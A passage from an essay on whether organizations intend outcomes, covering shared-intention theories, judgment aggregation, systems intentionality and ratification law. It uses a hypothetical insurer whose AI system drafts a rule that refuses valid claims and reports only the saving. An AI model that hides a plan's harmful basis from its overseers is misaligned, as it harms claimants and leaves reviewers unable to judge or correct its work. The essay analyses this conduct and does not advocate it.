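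Bratman denies that sharing an intention always creates obligations. He imagines two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing together after telling each other "no obligations". He also thinks that partners in ethnic cleansing don't owe each other their participation. Gilbert answers that an agreement like the singers' can cancel the usual effect of an obligation, and that partners in a bad project may owe each other actions they ought not to take. If Bratman is right, a system's inability to owe anyone anything doesn't prevent it from sharing an intention, though the other obstacles remain.

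### Members who do not care about the aim

The clerk who posts the refusal letters may not care whether the insurer saves money. Shapiro thinks philosophers have mostly neglected people like her. Philosophers have written about duets and house-painting, where everyone is committed to the activity and nobody gives orders. Armies of conscripts and large factories depend on authority, and they can't find enough people who all share the same goals.

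In *Acting together*, Kutz (2000) requires less of each member than Bratman does. On his account, people act together when each intends to do her own part in bringing about a collective end, which he calls a participatory intention. The officer who reads the summary intends to do her part in saving the insurer money. A colleague who signs everything in her queue may only intend to do her part in getting proposals approved. In Plan B, both help raise money from valid claimants, but neither intends to, because a person can't intend to contribute to an end she doesn't know about.

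Shapiro keeps Bratman's emphasis on plans but drops the requirement that every member intend the group's success. Members can share a plan that somebody designed for them if they accept it, which means being prepared to do their own parts and let others do theirs. The clerk meets this condition by posting the letters, even if she thinks the rule is stupid. An officer who doesn't care about the saving meets it by signing and letting the engineers do their work.

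This is the most realistic description of a large insurer, because it allows the organization to pursue an aim that few of its employees care about. It is less clear which plan the employees have accepted. If the plan includes everything in the engineer's design, they share a plan to raise money by refusing valid claims, although only the engineer knows that this is its purpose. It would be strange to say that people share a plan whose purpose they could not have discovered. The case for including that purpose is stronger if the officer could have found it explained in the full proposal than if the system only ever produced one line.

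### Comparing the verdicts

Three officers might put the rule into force. The first reads the summary and weighs it, the second reads it but cares about neither the saving nor the refusals, and the third signs without reading it. The table shows whether, under each theory, the signature makes adopting the rule the insurer's intention. For theories of shared intention, the question is whether the people who put the rule into force intend it together.

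| Theory | Informed approver | Indifferent approver | Signs unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| French: decision structure | Yes, if the rule fits policy | Yes, if the rule fits policy | Yes, if the rule fits policy and the procedure doesn't require her to read it |
| Ludwig: proxy agency | Yes, through her | Yes, through her | The insurer intentionally adopts a rule, but not this one in particular |
| Tuomela: operative members | Yes, with the refusals as an expected cost | The same, if she accepts both figures in her role | At most the rule, with no view about refusals |
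| Bratman: interlocking intentions | Yes, if the others intend it too and this is common knowledge | Only if she still intends that they adopt it | Only if she intends that they adopt it, whatever it contains |
| Gilbert: joint commitment | Yes, if the members are committed to her authority | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition, but only for what is in the open |
| Kutz: participatory intentions | Yes | Yes, if she means to do her part | Only as her part in approving proposals |
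| Shapiro: shared plan | Yes, if she accepts the plan | Yes, if she accepts the plan | Yes, if she accepts it and could have found out what it was |

Under all seven theories, the insurer, or the people acting for it, can intend to adopt the rule, but the signature alone does not make the 400 refusals an aim. That would also require something like an established policy of refusing valid claims, an open statement of the plan's purpose, or a person in authority who wants the refusals.

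The verdict changes if the engineer explains Plan B to the officer and she signs it to get the €400,000. She then intends the refusals as a means to that money, and does so in her role. On Tuomela's theory, the insurer has also accepted them as a means, and on Ludwig's, we can say it intends them through her. French's theory still requires the refusals to fit the insurer's policy, which is a reason to infer that policy from its conduct.

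### Whether an office can pass on an intention its holder lacks

A natural objection to the more generous verdicts is that the officer can't give the insurer an intention she doesn't have. If she signs the proposal without reading it, she has no attitude to the refusals and hardly any to the rule, so she has no intention that could count as the insurer's. On this view, treating her signature as the insurer's intention is a fiction, and only the people who wrote the proposal intended anything.

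The reply, which draws on Ludwig, is that an office confers a status, so it doesn't need to pass on a state of mind. A worker at the mint who spends the morning thinking about his holiday still produces real coins. Likewise, the officer's signature makes the rule the insurer's, whatever she was thinking about.

The objection also treats an office-holder's intentions as the organization's, which gives the wrong result when she has personal motives. If she signs Plan A to punish people who claim often, she intends the refusals, but it doesn't follow that the insurer wants to punish anyone. The fact that she has an attitude doesn't show whether it belongs to her job or is only hers, so something else has to separate the two. French uses policy to separate them, and Tuomela uses the role.

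Still, even on this reply, the officer must at least intend to sign off. Ludwig holds that what proxies do as proxies is essentially intentional, like playing chess, which nobody can do by accident. An officer who accidentally presses the approve button with her sleeve has not approved anything.

The officer's job probably requires more than signing. A spokesperson who reads out a prepared statement only has to deliver it, because the group has already decided what to say. The insurer gave the officer discretion so that somebody would judge the proposals. If she signs one without reading it, she uses that discretion without doing the work that goes with it. The insurer and its customers will usually accept the signature anyway, since they can't tell whether she read the proposal, and Keller's refusal letter is just as effective either way. That is a good reason to say that the insurer adopted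 the rule, but not that it weighed the refusals.

The reply has a further weakness. A company can adopt a rule or sign a contract just by having someone with the right status complete the right procedure, but it can't form an intention that way. Suppose the insurer's board resolves to pay every valid claim within a week, and afterwards nobody hires staff, changes a schedule or notices when the average wait reaches three weeks. Paying within a week is an official aim, but by Bratman's standard it isn't an intention, because it doesn't guide what the company does.

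For an aim to count as the organization's intention, people or systems must treat it as settled and act on it. They can do this even if the officer never had the aim herself. Suppose the full proposal for Plan B states that the saving will come from claims the insurer would otherwise pay, and the officer signs it unread. The engineers take her signature as their instruction. When refusals fall to 350 the following month, they tighten the rule until the number is back to 400. The insurer is now pursuing the refusals as a means, partly because she signed off. But the aim came from the proposal, and the engineers are the ones who keep acting on it. If they had instead loosened the rule to let valid claims through, we would have much less reason to think the insurer intended to refuse them.

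## Whether an organization can intend what no human in it intended

The engineers who tightened the rule to bring refusals back up to 400 knew what they were restoring. Suppose there are no such engineers. The AI system drafts Plan B, adjusts the rule every month to maintain the saving, and reports only the saving. The officer signs without reading, and nobody at the insurer knows that the saving comes from refusing valid claims. If the insurer intends the refusals in this case, that cannot be because a person there intends them.

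### A vote that most of the voters reject

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have argued that an organization can hold a view that most of its members reject, because of the way it combines their judgments. Suppose two AI modules and a human assess each of the insurer's new screening rules. The insurer adopts a rule if a majority of the three judges that it saves money and a majority judges that its refusals are acceptable.

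| | The rule saves money | The refusals are acceptable | Adopt the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First module | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second module | No | Yes | No |
| Human assessor | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both premises pass, so the insurer adopts the rule, even though two of the three assessors, including the human, think it should not. She could still stop the rule, but she signs it because she believes she ought to respect the result.

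If the insurer had let the assessors vote directly on the rule, they would have rejected it two to one. The insurer would then have been on record as holding that the rule saves money, that its refusals are acceptable, and that any rule meeting both conditions should be adopted, while declining to adopt this one. It would have had trouble explaining this inconsistency to a regulator, or using its earlier decisions to plan later ones.

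List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. Suppose a procedure gives every assessor the same weight, applies the same standard to every proposition, and always accepts either a proposition or its negation. In the table, two assessors accept each premise, and two accept that the premises are not both true. If two votes are enough, the insurer contradicts itself by accepting both premises and also accepting that they are not both true. If two votes are not enough, it has to accept the negation of each premise, which has only one vote. One vote is then enough, so it must also accept that both premises are true, which has the first module's vote, and it contradicts itself again.

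The insurer's procedure avoids the contradiction by taking votes only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. The insurer's conclusion about a rule therefore no longer depends only on its assessors' conclusions about that rule. List adds that in extreme cases a group may hold an attitude that none of its members shares.

The vote in the table still does not amount to an intention to refuse valid claims. The assessors judged the refusals an acceptable drawback, and nobody asked them whether the refusals produce the saving. Even if the rule is Plan B, the insurer has only decided to adopt it while foreseeing 400 refusals, much like the officer who reads the summary.

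The result could change if the assessors voted on different questions. Suppose the insurer asks them whether it needs another €400,000 a month, whether refusing 400 valid claims would raise that money, and whether raising it this way is acceptable. Each assessor answers no to a different question and yes to the other two. Every premise passes by two to one, so the insurer adopts a plan to raise money by refusing valid claims, even though all three assessors would have voted against the plan itself. The refusals are now a means in the plan that the procedure selected. Even if the human assessor signs the plan out of respect for the vote, she still thinks the insurer should not carry it out.

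### From a decision to an intention

An intention has to keep guiding action after it is formed. In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman explains how an organization's decisions can do this. He starts from social rules, which he understands roughly as policies that people share about how to act. Some of these rules set up procedures, such as one that gives a committee authority to settle a budget. When people generally follow such rules, the outcome of the procedure can work in the organization much as an intention works in a person. It requires staff to work out how to carry it out, rules out conflicting projects and lets departments coordinate their plans. The people involved don't each have to intend the outcome; they may disagree about it, and some may go along only because it is their job.

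On this theory, the vote on the three questions would produce an institutional intention to refuse valid claims if the insurer's claims department then looked for valid claims to refuse and turned down an appeals process that would pay them all. If the insurer never acted on the plan, it would have made a decision without forming an intention.

The case where she signs Plan B without reading it is harder, because the procedure's outcome could be only "adopt this rule and save €400,000" or it could include everything in the AI system's design. The best guide to what the insurer intends is what happens after she signs. If the system restores the refusals whenever they fall, as the engineers did, the insurer is pursuing them as a means. If the system leaves the rule alone whatever happens, the insurer intends to run the rule and save money, but there is little reason to say it intends to refuse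 valid claims.

Bratman's book is about human organization, so counting a program's adjustments as part of an institution's conduct extends his theory. The extension seems fair here because people at the insurer gave the system the job of adjusting the rule, and they treat the results as the insurer's rule. If a clerk made the same adjustments by following a manual, nobody would doubt that the insurer was making them.

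### What a company's systems reveal

Some lawyers infer a company's state of mind from its conduct. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, sets out a theory she calls Systems Intentionality. A company has no natural mind, so it can pursue its purposes only through systems of conduct, which are coordinated policies, procedures and working practices. Bant argues that these systems manifest the company's state of mind, meaning that they both reveal it and make it what it is.

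She compares a company to a cook following a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a food processor beats the eggs or a helper folds in the flour, mistakenly believing that this will ruin the cake. But if the cook claims to be making a cake, keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, it becomes hard to deny that the cook means to make pancakes.

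What an employee thinks while performing her step in a company's system often doesn't matter, as long as she performs it correctly. Bant's theory doesn't require the AI to intend anything either. Bant treats automated tools as parts of the company's system, not as agents, and looks at their default settings and parameters for evidence of what the company was trying to achieve.

She distinguishes general from specific intention. A company always intends the coordinated conduct its system exists to produce, but whether it also intends a particular result is a separate question. Under both plans, then, the insurer intends to refuse the claims the rule picks out. Whether it intends to refuse valid claims depends on further facts about the system.

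Bant also thinks we can presume that a company knows the critical features of a system it runs successfully, because complicated routines rarely work by accident. If the company says it made a mistake, it should have to prove it. Plan B produces its saving only if it catches valid claims that the insurer would otherwise pay, so the insurer would presumably know this even if none of its employees did. Plan A's rule works just as well without the refusals, so we would need other evidence that the insurer knew about them, such as the monthly complaint figures.

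### The Australian college case

In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered the systems of a college that sold online vocational courses. The government paid each student's fees, and the student then owed it that amount plus a 20% loan fee, repayable through the tax system once they earned enough. In September 2015 the College removed two enrolment controls that had reduced a known risk of people being enrolled without realizing it or in courses that did not suit them. Under one of these controls, the College had withdrawn some students itself, which protected people who never logged on and whom it could not reach.

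Australian law prohibits unconscionable conduct in trade, which roughly means business conduct bad enough to offend conscience. The College argued that its conduct was not unconscionable because it had not intended these risks to come about. *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) reproduces the response of Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, who thought this argument left out important facts. The trial judge had found that the College made the changes to reverse a fall in its market share, knowing that more unsuitable students were likely to enrol and remain enrolled until it could claim their fees. He had also said the situation would have been quite different if the College had been trying to protect people and had misjudged how to do it.

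Justice Gordon and Justice Edelman, writing separately, found the College's state of mind in its systems. Gordon wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". Both judges cited the work of Bant, who says they found that the College had acted knowingly and intentionally, without requiring evidence of a responsible individual whose state of mind the law could attribute to it. She acknowledges that they endorsed her theory only in part and only for the issues in the case.

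The decision is good authority for looking at a company's systems, but it doesn't test whether a company can intend something that no human in it intended. Blake Wills, chief operating officer of the College's parent company, knew the essential facts, and Gageler and Jagot agreed with the trial judge that he had been knowingly concerned in the College's conduct from the day of the changes. According to a note by the law firm JWS, all the judges also thought that exposing people to the risk was enough, on the facts, to make the conduct unconscionable, so the College could lose without proof that it wanted people to enrol unwittingly.

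### Purposes and predictable effects

Another law firm, Sparke Helmore, draws two lessons from the case. A court can infer a company's intentions from its systems, and a company can be liable for a foreseeable risk that its system creates, whether or not it intends the risk to come about. Conflating these lessons would imply that companies intend every predictable effect of their systems.

An organization can knowingly keep a rule that produces a result without intending that result. Any screen for fraud misses some fraud. Suppose the insurer knows that it pays about 100 fraudulent claims a month and leaves its rule unchanged for years because a stricter one would cost too much. It is not trying to pay fraudsters, even though the payments, like the cook's pancakes, keep coming and nobody changes the procedure that produces them.

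Bant can reply that specific intention is a separate question, and that we should judge it from the whole system over time, including its audits and the company's responses to harm. This is a good reply, but failure to correct an effect is weaker evidence of intention than her example suggests. A company may leave an effect alone because it wants the effect or because preventing it would be too expensive. Under Plan A, the insurer could go on refusing 400 valid claims a month for years and still be glad if the refusals stopped.

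A more informative test is what happens when the effect gets smaller. If fraudulent payments fell to zero, the insurer would have no reason to restore them. A system that has to save €400,000 would replace lost refusals under Plan B but not under Plan A, even if nobody had written "refuse valid claims" into the program.

The college case is closer to Plan B than to Plan A. On the trial judge's findings, removing the controls could bring the College extra fees by keeping people enrolled whom it would previously have withdrawn. The College may not have cared whether those people were unsuitable, but it would have lost much of the benefit if enough of them had withdrawn themselves.

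### Software as part of the company's mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis proposes that the algorithms a company relies on can be part of its mind. He adapts the "extended mind thesis" that a person's mind can include tools outside the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the thesis in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful information in a notebook. Otto always carries the notebook and trusts its contents, so they argue that it serves as his memory and that an address written in it is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up.

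Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" the information on their servers and "intend" the decisions their automated systems reach. Otherwise, he warns, companies could escape liability by transferring decisions from employees to algorithms. The unread Plan B is the sort of case he has in mind, because the people who might have been at fault knew almost nothing.

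Otto's trust in his notebook is important to the example. If he checked every address with a neighbour before believing it, the notebook would be more like a source of suggestions. Similarly, an officer who examines each proposal treats the AI system as an adviser whose plans remain suggestions until she accepts them. If she signs everything unread, the system is more like Otto's notebook. Her carelessness is a reason to deny that Plan B was her own plan, but also a reason to say it was the insurer's.

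Not everything in a mind is an intention, since people think of plans they never adopt. Even if the AI system is part of the insurer's mind, a proposal waiting for a signature could be only a plan the insurer has considered but not adopted. Diamantis writes about decisions that automated systems reach, and whether the insurer's system has reached one depends on what is left for the officer to decide.

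List suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people and procedures rather than electronics, and he expects the boundary between the two to blur as organizations use more technology. But he also thinks that a sufficiently autonomous AI system is a new agent, distinct from the people who design, own and operate it. If the insurer's system is an agent of this kind, its aims don't automatically belong to the insurer, just as an employee's personal aims don't automatically belong to the employer.

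The panel of three assessors fits both parts of this view. If the second module had voted that the refusals were unacceptable, the rule would have failed, even though the human assessor's opinions would have been the same. So the insurer's decision can change even when the opinions of the people there don't. But this doesn't mean that the insurer's conclusions are the second module's, since the module also voted that the rule would not save money and the insurer decided that it would.

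### Whether the AI's plan contains intentions

Calling Plan B "the AI's plan" may wrongly imply that the system intended something. Suppose the system generates 1,000 possible rules, tests each on last year's claims and submits the one that saves the most. Plan B saves the most because it refuses valid claims. But the system may be unable to represent that a claim is valid, or that refusing it is a means to anything. The refusals explain why the system selected the rule, much as long necks may explain why giraffes survived, but neither explanation requires an intention.

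A different system might record that people with handwritten invoices rarely appeal, refuse them for that reason, and look for a similar group when the number of refusals falls. The case that this system intends the refusals is much stronger, because it works out how to bring them about and adjusts when they don't happen. Its written explanation alone would not be enough to show intent, since a system can give a plausible account of a choice it made in some other way.

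Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a way to measure how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, without claiming that it is conscious. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), temporal commitment and coherence, and average the five scores. An average of at least 3.0 but below 3.6 would put it at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. They think developers can largely control the result through design choices, such as limiting how much a system remembers or how far ahead it plans.

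The average could mislead someone judging the insurer's case. A system that scored 4 for purpose, 4 for commitment, 3 for volition, 3 for coherence and 1 for foresight would average 3.0 and reach level 3, although it hardly anticipated the consequences of what it did. It might pursue a saving with great determination without foreseeing that valid claimants would bear the loss. Chiappetta and Mahari have proposed the test but not yet validated it.

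In an experiment reported in *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a working web server that required users to log in, then introduced faults such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. When a command failed, it usually tried another approach and hardly ever just repeated the command. Gervais and Nay point out that courts often infer purpose from this sort of persistence.

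The experiment is reasonable evidence that such an agent can keep pursuing an end someone has given it, at least during a short technical task. It is weaker evidence about means, because the agent readily switched methods. In Plan B, the end is the saving and the refusals are only a means. A closer test would run a copy of the insurer's system on simulated claims, reverse some of its refusals of valid claims and check whether it looked for other claims to refuse instead. The test could also offer the system a harmless way to save the same amount. Switching to that option would not show that the system had never intended the refusals, since people also drop an intended means when they find a better one.

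### Are corporate intentions only "as-if"?

Manuel Velasquez doubts that even an ordinary company, run entirely by people, literally has intentions. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he draws on John Searle's distinction between things that really have mental states and things we merely describe as if they did. We might say a dry lawn is thirsty, for example, though it doesn't want anything. Velasquez thinks we speak in much the same way when we say a company intends something, and that the only real intentions are those of its members. In Plan B unread, no member intends the refusals, so on his view there is no real intention behind them.

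List argues from economics that treating firms as agents helps to explain what they do, whereas calling a lawn thirsty adds nothing to what we know about how it absorbs water. He counts the usefulness of such a description as evidence that something really has beliefs and goals and acts on them, though he doesn't think usefulness alone makes it an agent. The insurer, for example, stores a savings target, compares each month's results with it and changes the rule when they fall short.

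Velasquez could correctly reply that a thermostat also compares a reading with a target. If a real intention requires consciousness, the insurer probably doesn't have one. But on Bratman's and List's accounts, whether a state is an intention depends on what it does, and an insurer's plans do much more than a thermostat's setting. Staff use them to hire people, set budgets and reject other projects. It seems reasonable to call such a state an intention while leaving open whether the insurer can deserve blame for it.

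Gervais and Nay think the dispute hardly matters for legal purposes. They argue that intent in law is a tool for deciding when legal consequences apply, and has never been simply a report of what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. American statutes also recognize contracts that electronic systems make without human review. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to use such a system for transactions supplies the necessary intent. They would likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it, without making the system a legal person.

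This is a good answer for a court deciding whether a contract binds the insurer. It is less useful for finding out what the insurer was aiming at, because legal tests of intent often use a different criterion. In American tort law, a person can intend a harm if she knows with substantial certainty that it will result. By that standard, the officer who reads the summary of Plan A might well intend the refusals, although they contribute nothing to her purpose. A judge could have good reasons to treat the two plans alike, but the plans would still differ in what happens when somebody offers to stop the refusals.

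### Whether the plan was the insurer's before she signed

While the officer can still stop the rule, Plan B would normally be only a proposal. The procedure that Bratman's theory relies on is unfinished, and Bant's theory requires the insurer to have put the rule to use, which it has not yet done. When the officer signs without reading the rule, she completes the procedure and makes the rule the insurer's. She adds nothing to the insurer's reasons for it, because she doesn't know any. The refusals become the insurer's means when the system starts to maintain them under her approval.

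In some organizations, though, the signature comes too late to make much difference. Suppose the finance department adds the €400,000 to next month's budget on the day the system proposes the rule, and managers cancel a cheaper handling process because they no longer need it. Both are already treating the proposal as settled. The officer could still upset their plans by refusing, but if she has never refused anything, they have good reason to expect she won't.

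The arrangements for approval are also part of how the insurer operates. It may have given the system a savings target, accepted summaries that leave out where the money comes from, and assigned the review to someone with no time to read the proposals. If these arrangements have repeatedly produced rules like Plan B, and the insurer has kept the money and replaced any refusals it lost, that record is evidence of a policy in French's sense. There is then a strong case that, before the latest proposal arrived, the insurer already intended to raise money from valid claimants.

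Justice Edelman's version of the systems approach might not go so far. In a passage Bant quotes, he describes systems built with the authority of senior people who control the company. Bant objects that companies also develop systems through practice, and that requiring formal approval would let them plead ignorance of habits they had trained and rewarded. Her wider view seems right for an insurer that has followed the same routine for years. It is harder to apply to the first rule of this kind, because there is no practice yet and only the officer's signature turns the AI system's proposal into something the insurer does.

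## What the law requires before approval counts as adoption

Roman lawyers considered when a person's approval makes someone else's act his own. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, wrote that if a debtor pays a man with no authority to collect for the creditor, the creditor's later approval cancels the debt. His reason was that ratification is comparable to a mandate, an instruction given beforehand. He applied the same principle to wrongs. If one man drives a landholder off his land by force and another approves of it afterwards, the law treats both men as having driven him off.

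Under the maxim, the law treats the approver as if he had given an order, even if he gave none. A collection of church law that Pope Boniface VIII issued in 1298 repeated that ratification applies retroactively, and added that a person can ratify only what someone else did in his name. If the insurer's officer approves the June refusals in July, the law can attribute them to the insurer without finding that anyone intended them in June.

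### What the modern rule asks for

Suppose a trainee with no authority over screening rules switches the new rule on in June, and the officer discovers this in July and keeps the rule. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a standard jury instruction, lists what Ms Keller would have to prove to hold the insurer responsible through ratification. The trainee must have purported to act for the insurer. The insurer must have learned what he did, including all the material facts, and then approved it. A jury can infer approval from the insurer's conduct, such as voluntarily keeping the benefits.

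If the officer instead signs before anyone applies the rule, as in the original case, nobody needs to ratify anything, because her signature gives actual authority to the people who carry out the rule. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that the principal wants him to act.

Authority given in advance requires less of the principal than ratification does. DeMott notes that a principal can consent beforehand to everything an agent does on her behalf, without considering each deal. To ratify an act, she must know the material facts and make clear which act she is adopting. An officer who signs a proposal unread in May may therefore bind the insurer more easily than one who keeps the trainee's rule in July, even if the two know equally little. The difference makes sense because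 someone who gives authority in advance has to leave some details open, whereas by July the details exist and somebody can tell the officer about them.

### How much the approver must know

DeMott's example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado Court of Appeals case. George Siener hired a lawyer to sue over a car accident. The lawyer settled the claim for $25,000 without asking him, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. Siener applied to a state fund for clients whose lawyers steal from them, received $25,000 and kept it. When he revived his lawsuit about a year later, the defendants argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money, by basing his application on the settlement, and by failing to reject it in time.

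The trial court agreed with them, but the appeal court thought the evidence was too unclear to decide the point without a further hearing. Siener had no lawyer when he applied to the fund, and neither its rules nor the agreement he signed indicated that accepting its money would confirm the settlement. He also might not have known that he could reject the settlement. The appeal court would not hold him to a choice he might not have realized he was making.

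An insurer with a legal department would find it harder to claim that kind of innocence. Nor does an approver always need to know everything for the approval to count as adoption. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), a man who had received an unlawful advertising text message claimed that five companies had ratified the sender's conduct. Only one of them had an agency relationship with the sender. The court held that this company was not bound, because it didn't know about the violation and knew nothing that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. But as Locke Lord (2018) explains, the court also recognized that a principal can choose to ratify while aware that she lacks the relevant knowledge, in which case she takes the risk of what she doesn't know.

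This could matter a great deal for an officer who keeps the trainee's rule without opening the summary. She doesn't know about the refusals, but she knows she hasn't read the summary. Under the reasoning in *Kristensen*, that may be enough to bind the insurer, although she can hardly have intended refusals she had never heard of. The Ninth Circuit's own model jury instruction is more favourable to her because it requires full knowledge.

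The officer who reads the summary knows that 400 valid claims failed, but not which ones. Another Ninth Circuit case, *Henderson*, suggests that she may know enough. USA Funds used outside debt collectors, who called borrowers to recover student loans. According to the National Law Review, the court thought a reasonable jury could conclude that USA Funds had accepted loan payments while knowing that some of the calls may have been illegal. If the jury also found that USA Funds knew the material facts, keeping the payments would amount to ratification.

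Whether the source of the saving is a material fact depends on the complaint. Keller lost €1,000 under either plan, so the officer who reads the summary arguably knows everything that matters to a claim for that money. But if Keller accused the insurer of setting out to profit from valid claimants, the most important fact would be that the saving came from the refusals, which the summary omits.

### Consent against fairness

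DeMott explains the unevenness of ratification law as a compromise between binding the principal only to what she consents to and being fair to the people who dealt with her agent. A principal who learns of an unauthorized contract can wait to see how the market moves and ratify only if the deal has become a good one, while the other party believes it is already binding. German law therefore lets the other party demand an answer, and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. The American rule lets the other party withdraw before the principal ratifies.

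The Colorado court made a similar compromise for Siener. If the trial court found that he hadn't ratified the settlement, he could sue, but only after placing the $25,000 in escrow. Any damages he won would be reduced by the amount the other driver's insurer had already paid, so the insurer would not pay it twice.

Fairness also explains why a principal usually can't ratify only the parts of a contract she likes, since the other party might end up with a contract it had never agreed to. By ratifying a contract, she also becomes responsible for the means her agent used to obtain it, such as misrepresentations. Suppose a broker without authority sells the insurer's policies by promising customers that it pays every claim within two days. The insurer can't keep the premiums and disown the promise. This resembles the view that an officer who adopts a plan intends its means, but the law's reason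 is that splitting the deal would be unfair to the customers, whatever the insurer wanted.

Silence is weaker evidence of consent. A principal does not consent merely by learning the facts and saying nothing. Her silence may count if earlier dealings gave her reason to know that the other party would take it as agreement. Keeping a benefit also suggests consent, though the principal may not know how the agent obtained it, or may have a separate right to it. South African law is especially protective of a silent principal. Under it, her conduct amounts to ratification only if it has no other reasonable interpretation.

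Under Plan B, the insurer still holds €1,000 from each of the 400 claimants when the officer learns what the trainee did. It could return the money, so keeping it after that looks like approval. Under Plan A, the insurer has already paid that money into the compensation fund by then. Its gain was cheaper handling in June, which it can't easily give back.

People also approve things to avoid something worse. In an example from the Restatement, an agent lends his principal's money to someone without permission, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what she can, but the agent is still liable to her. In *Chong v. Mardirossian Akaragian LLP* (2026), the California Court of Appeal considered whether clients who ratify an unauthorized settlement after firing their lawyers still owe those lawyers the agreed fee. *Client May Ratify An Unauthorized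 Settlement Unless It Was Not Truly Voluntary*, from California Attorney's Fees, reports that the clients owed the fee because neither duress nor a need to limit their losses had forced them to ratify. If switching off the trainee's rule would stop all payments for a month, the officer's decision to leave it on for that month would be little evidence that she approved of it.

### Can anyone ratify what software did?

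In the version of the opening case where a configuration error switched the rule on, no trainee was involved. This is a problem because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger's textbook on agency law (2011) states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. In *Kristensen*, four of the five companies avoided liability without any inquiry into what they knew. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) explains that they had nothing to ratify because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The insurer could make the same argument about its AI system.

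Recent work mostly supports the first step of that argument. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat AI agents as tools, arguing that software can't have a consensual relationship with a person and that the threat of liability can't discipline it as it does a human agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit took a similar view in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for its users. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court concluded the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The case concerned a law against computer hacking, so it didn't decide whether anyone can ratify an AI system's output.

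However, the argument may not help the insurer much. If the system is a tool, the refusals may have been the insurer's own acts from the start, and it would have nothing to ratify, just as a company doesn't ratify letters from its own printer. In a Canadian case that Desai and Riedl discuss, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. The tribunal rejected this defence, and the customer didn't need to show that anyone at the airline had approved the chatbot's answer.

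Other lawyers expect ratification to apply to AI systems anyway. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* suggests that an AI agent's unauthorized act may bind a company that later accepts it or fails to challenge it, but notes that US courts have not settled the question. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* also says the doctrine will likely be relevant where a company knowingly accepts the benefits. A court could reach this result without treating software as able to consent. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as their discretion and their users' lack of information. A court could similarly borrow the rule that an approver must know the facts and make a choice.

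The best solution is to find a human act to ratify. If an engineer ran the system without permission, the officer can ratify the engineer's act. If the rule started purely by accident, the insurer is running its own tool, and the officer's decision in July matters mainly for later refusals.

A tool's user doesn't necessarily intend everything the tool does. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes that courts ask whose errand an AI agent was running, and then whether the user who set the errand had the intention that the hacking law requires. This works well when a user tells an assistant to buy something on Amazon, because the user wants it to enter the site. The officer's errand was to save €400,000 a month. If she never asked for refusals, the errand alone can't show that she intended them.

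### Approving a decision and its basis

American law requires more than officials' approval of an employee's decision before it holds a city responsible for that decision. In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), an architect who worked for the city had successfully appealed a suspension. He was later transferred and then laid off, and he claimed that officials were punishing him for his appeals. Under federal civil rights law, a city is liable only if the wrong comes from its own policy, not merely because it employs the wrongdoer.

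Justice O'Connor, writing for four members of the Supreme Court, explained that a city is responsible when its authorized policymakers "approve a subordinate's decision and the basis for it". Going along with a subordinate's discretionary decisions is not enough. If a subordinate secretly proposes a layoff as retaliation, and a policymaker approves it because she believes the budget requires it, she has not approved the retaliation. The subordinate's reason does not become the city's, even though the policymaker could have stopped the layoff.

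This test doesn't govern the insurer, which is not a city, but it fits the running case very well. An officer who reads the summary can meet the test under Plan A by endorsing the wish to cut handling costs, but she can't meet it under Plan B because she has never seen that plan's basis. When policymakers approve an unlawful basis, the law treats that reason as the city's own, which comes close to finding an institutional intention.

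The opinion left open the possibility of adoption even when nobody expressly approves the basis. A series of decisions by a subordinate might show a custom that the supervisor must have known about. If an insurer's officer has signed five rules like Plan B and seen the complaints after each one, the insurer would have trouble describing the sixth as an isolated decision.

### Adopting conduct and applauding it

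International law sets a different test in Article 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 11, conduct that would otherwise belong to someone else, such as a private group, becomes a state's "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. In its commentary, the Commission distinguishes adoption from support or endorsement, so a riot does not become a state's conduct just because the government praises it.

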